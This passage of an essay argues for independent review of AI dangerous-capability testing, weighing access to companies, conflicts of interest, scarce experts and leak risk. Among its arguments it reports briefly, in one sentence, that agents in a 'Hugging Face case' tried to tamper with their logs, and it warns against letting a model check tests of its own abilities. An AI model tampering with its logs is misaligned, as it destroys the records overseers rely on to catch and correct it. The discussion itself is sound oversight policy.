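Outside reviewers also depend on the AI companies, even if they take no payment, because a company that controls access can withdraw it. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to see Sol's unedited reasoning, and will need it again for the next model. A shared fund would solve the problem of payment, but guaranteeing access would require a law or a contract that the company can't cancel after a bad report.

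The problem is smaller for someone reviewing a government institute. The institute already holds the tasks, scores and transcripts, so a government could show the reviewer most of the record without asking a company for anything new, as long as its testing agreements allowed this. The reviewer would still have to avoid conflicts of interest, since the people who understand these tests have often worked for a developer, an institute or METR, or hope to. A published list of each reviewer's past employers and clients would help.

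A more serious objection is that there are too few experts. OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems required at least 828 reviews by engineers, and the human part of its second audit required about 1,430. Software engineers are far easier to find than virologists with security clearance. If a reviewer hired ten good testers away from AISI, Britain's tests might get worse even if the reviews of them improved.

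But a review takes much less labour than the original work, as the six days at OpenAI showed. Reviewers can check a random sample and concentrate on the results that matter most for a decision. AI can do some of the searching, as it did for FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, though on SWE-Bench Pro OpenAI's human engineers found more broken tasks than its agents did. It would be unwise to let a model check a test of its own dangerous abilities without close supervision, especially after the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with their logs. Institutes could also lend staff to one another for a few weeks, which would spread expertise instead of using it up.

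The last objection is that every additional person with access could leak something. This is a good reason to limit the number of reviewers, but it doesn't justify having none. Reviewers can read the record on the institute's own computers and leave without a copy, as the MAX team did with some of Boeing's files at the company. They rarely need the model's weights, and for many purposes they don't need its most dangerous answers. For example, they can check whether a hacking task was solvable, or whether the testers set a reasonable budget, without reading the model's answers about anthrax.
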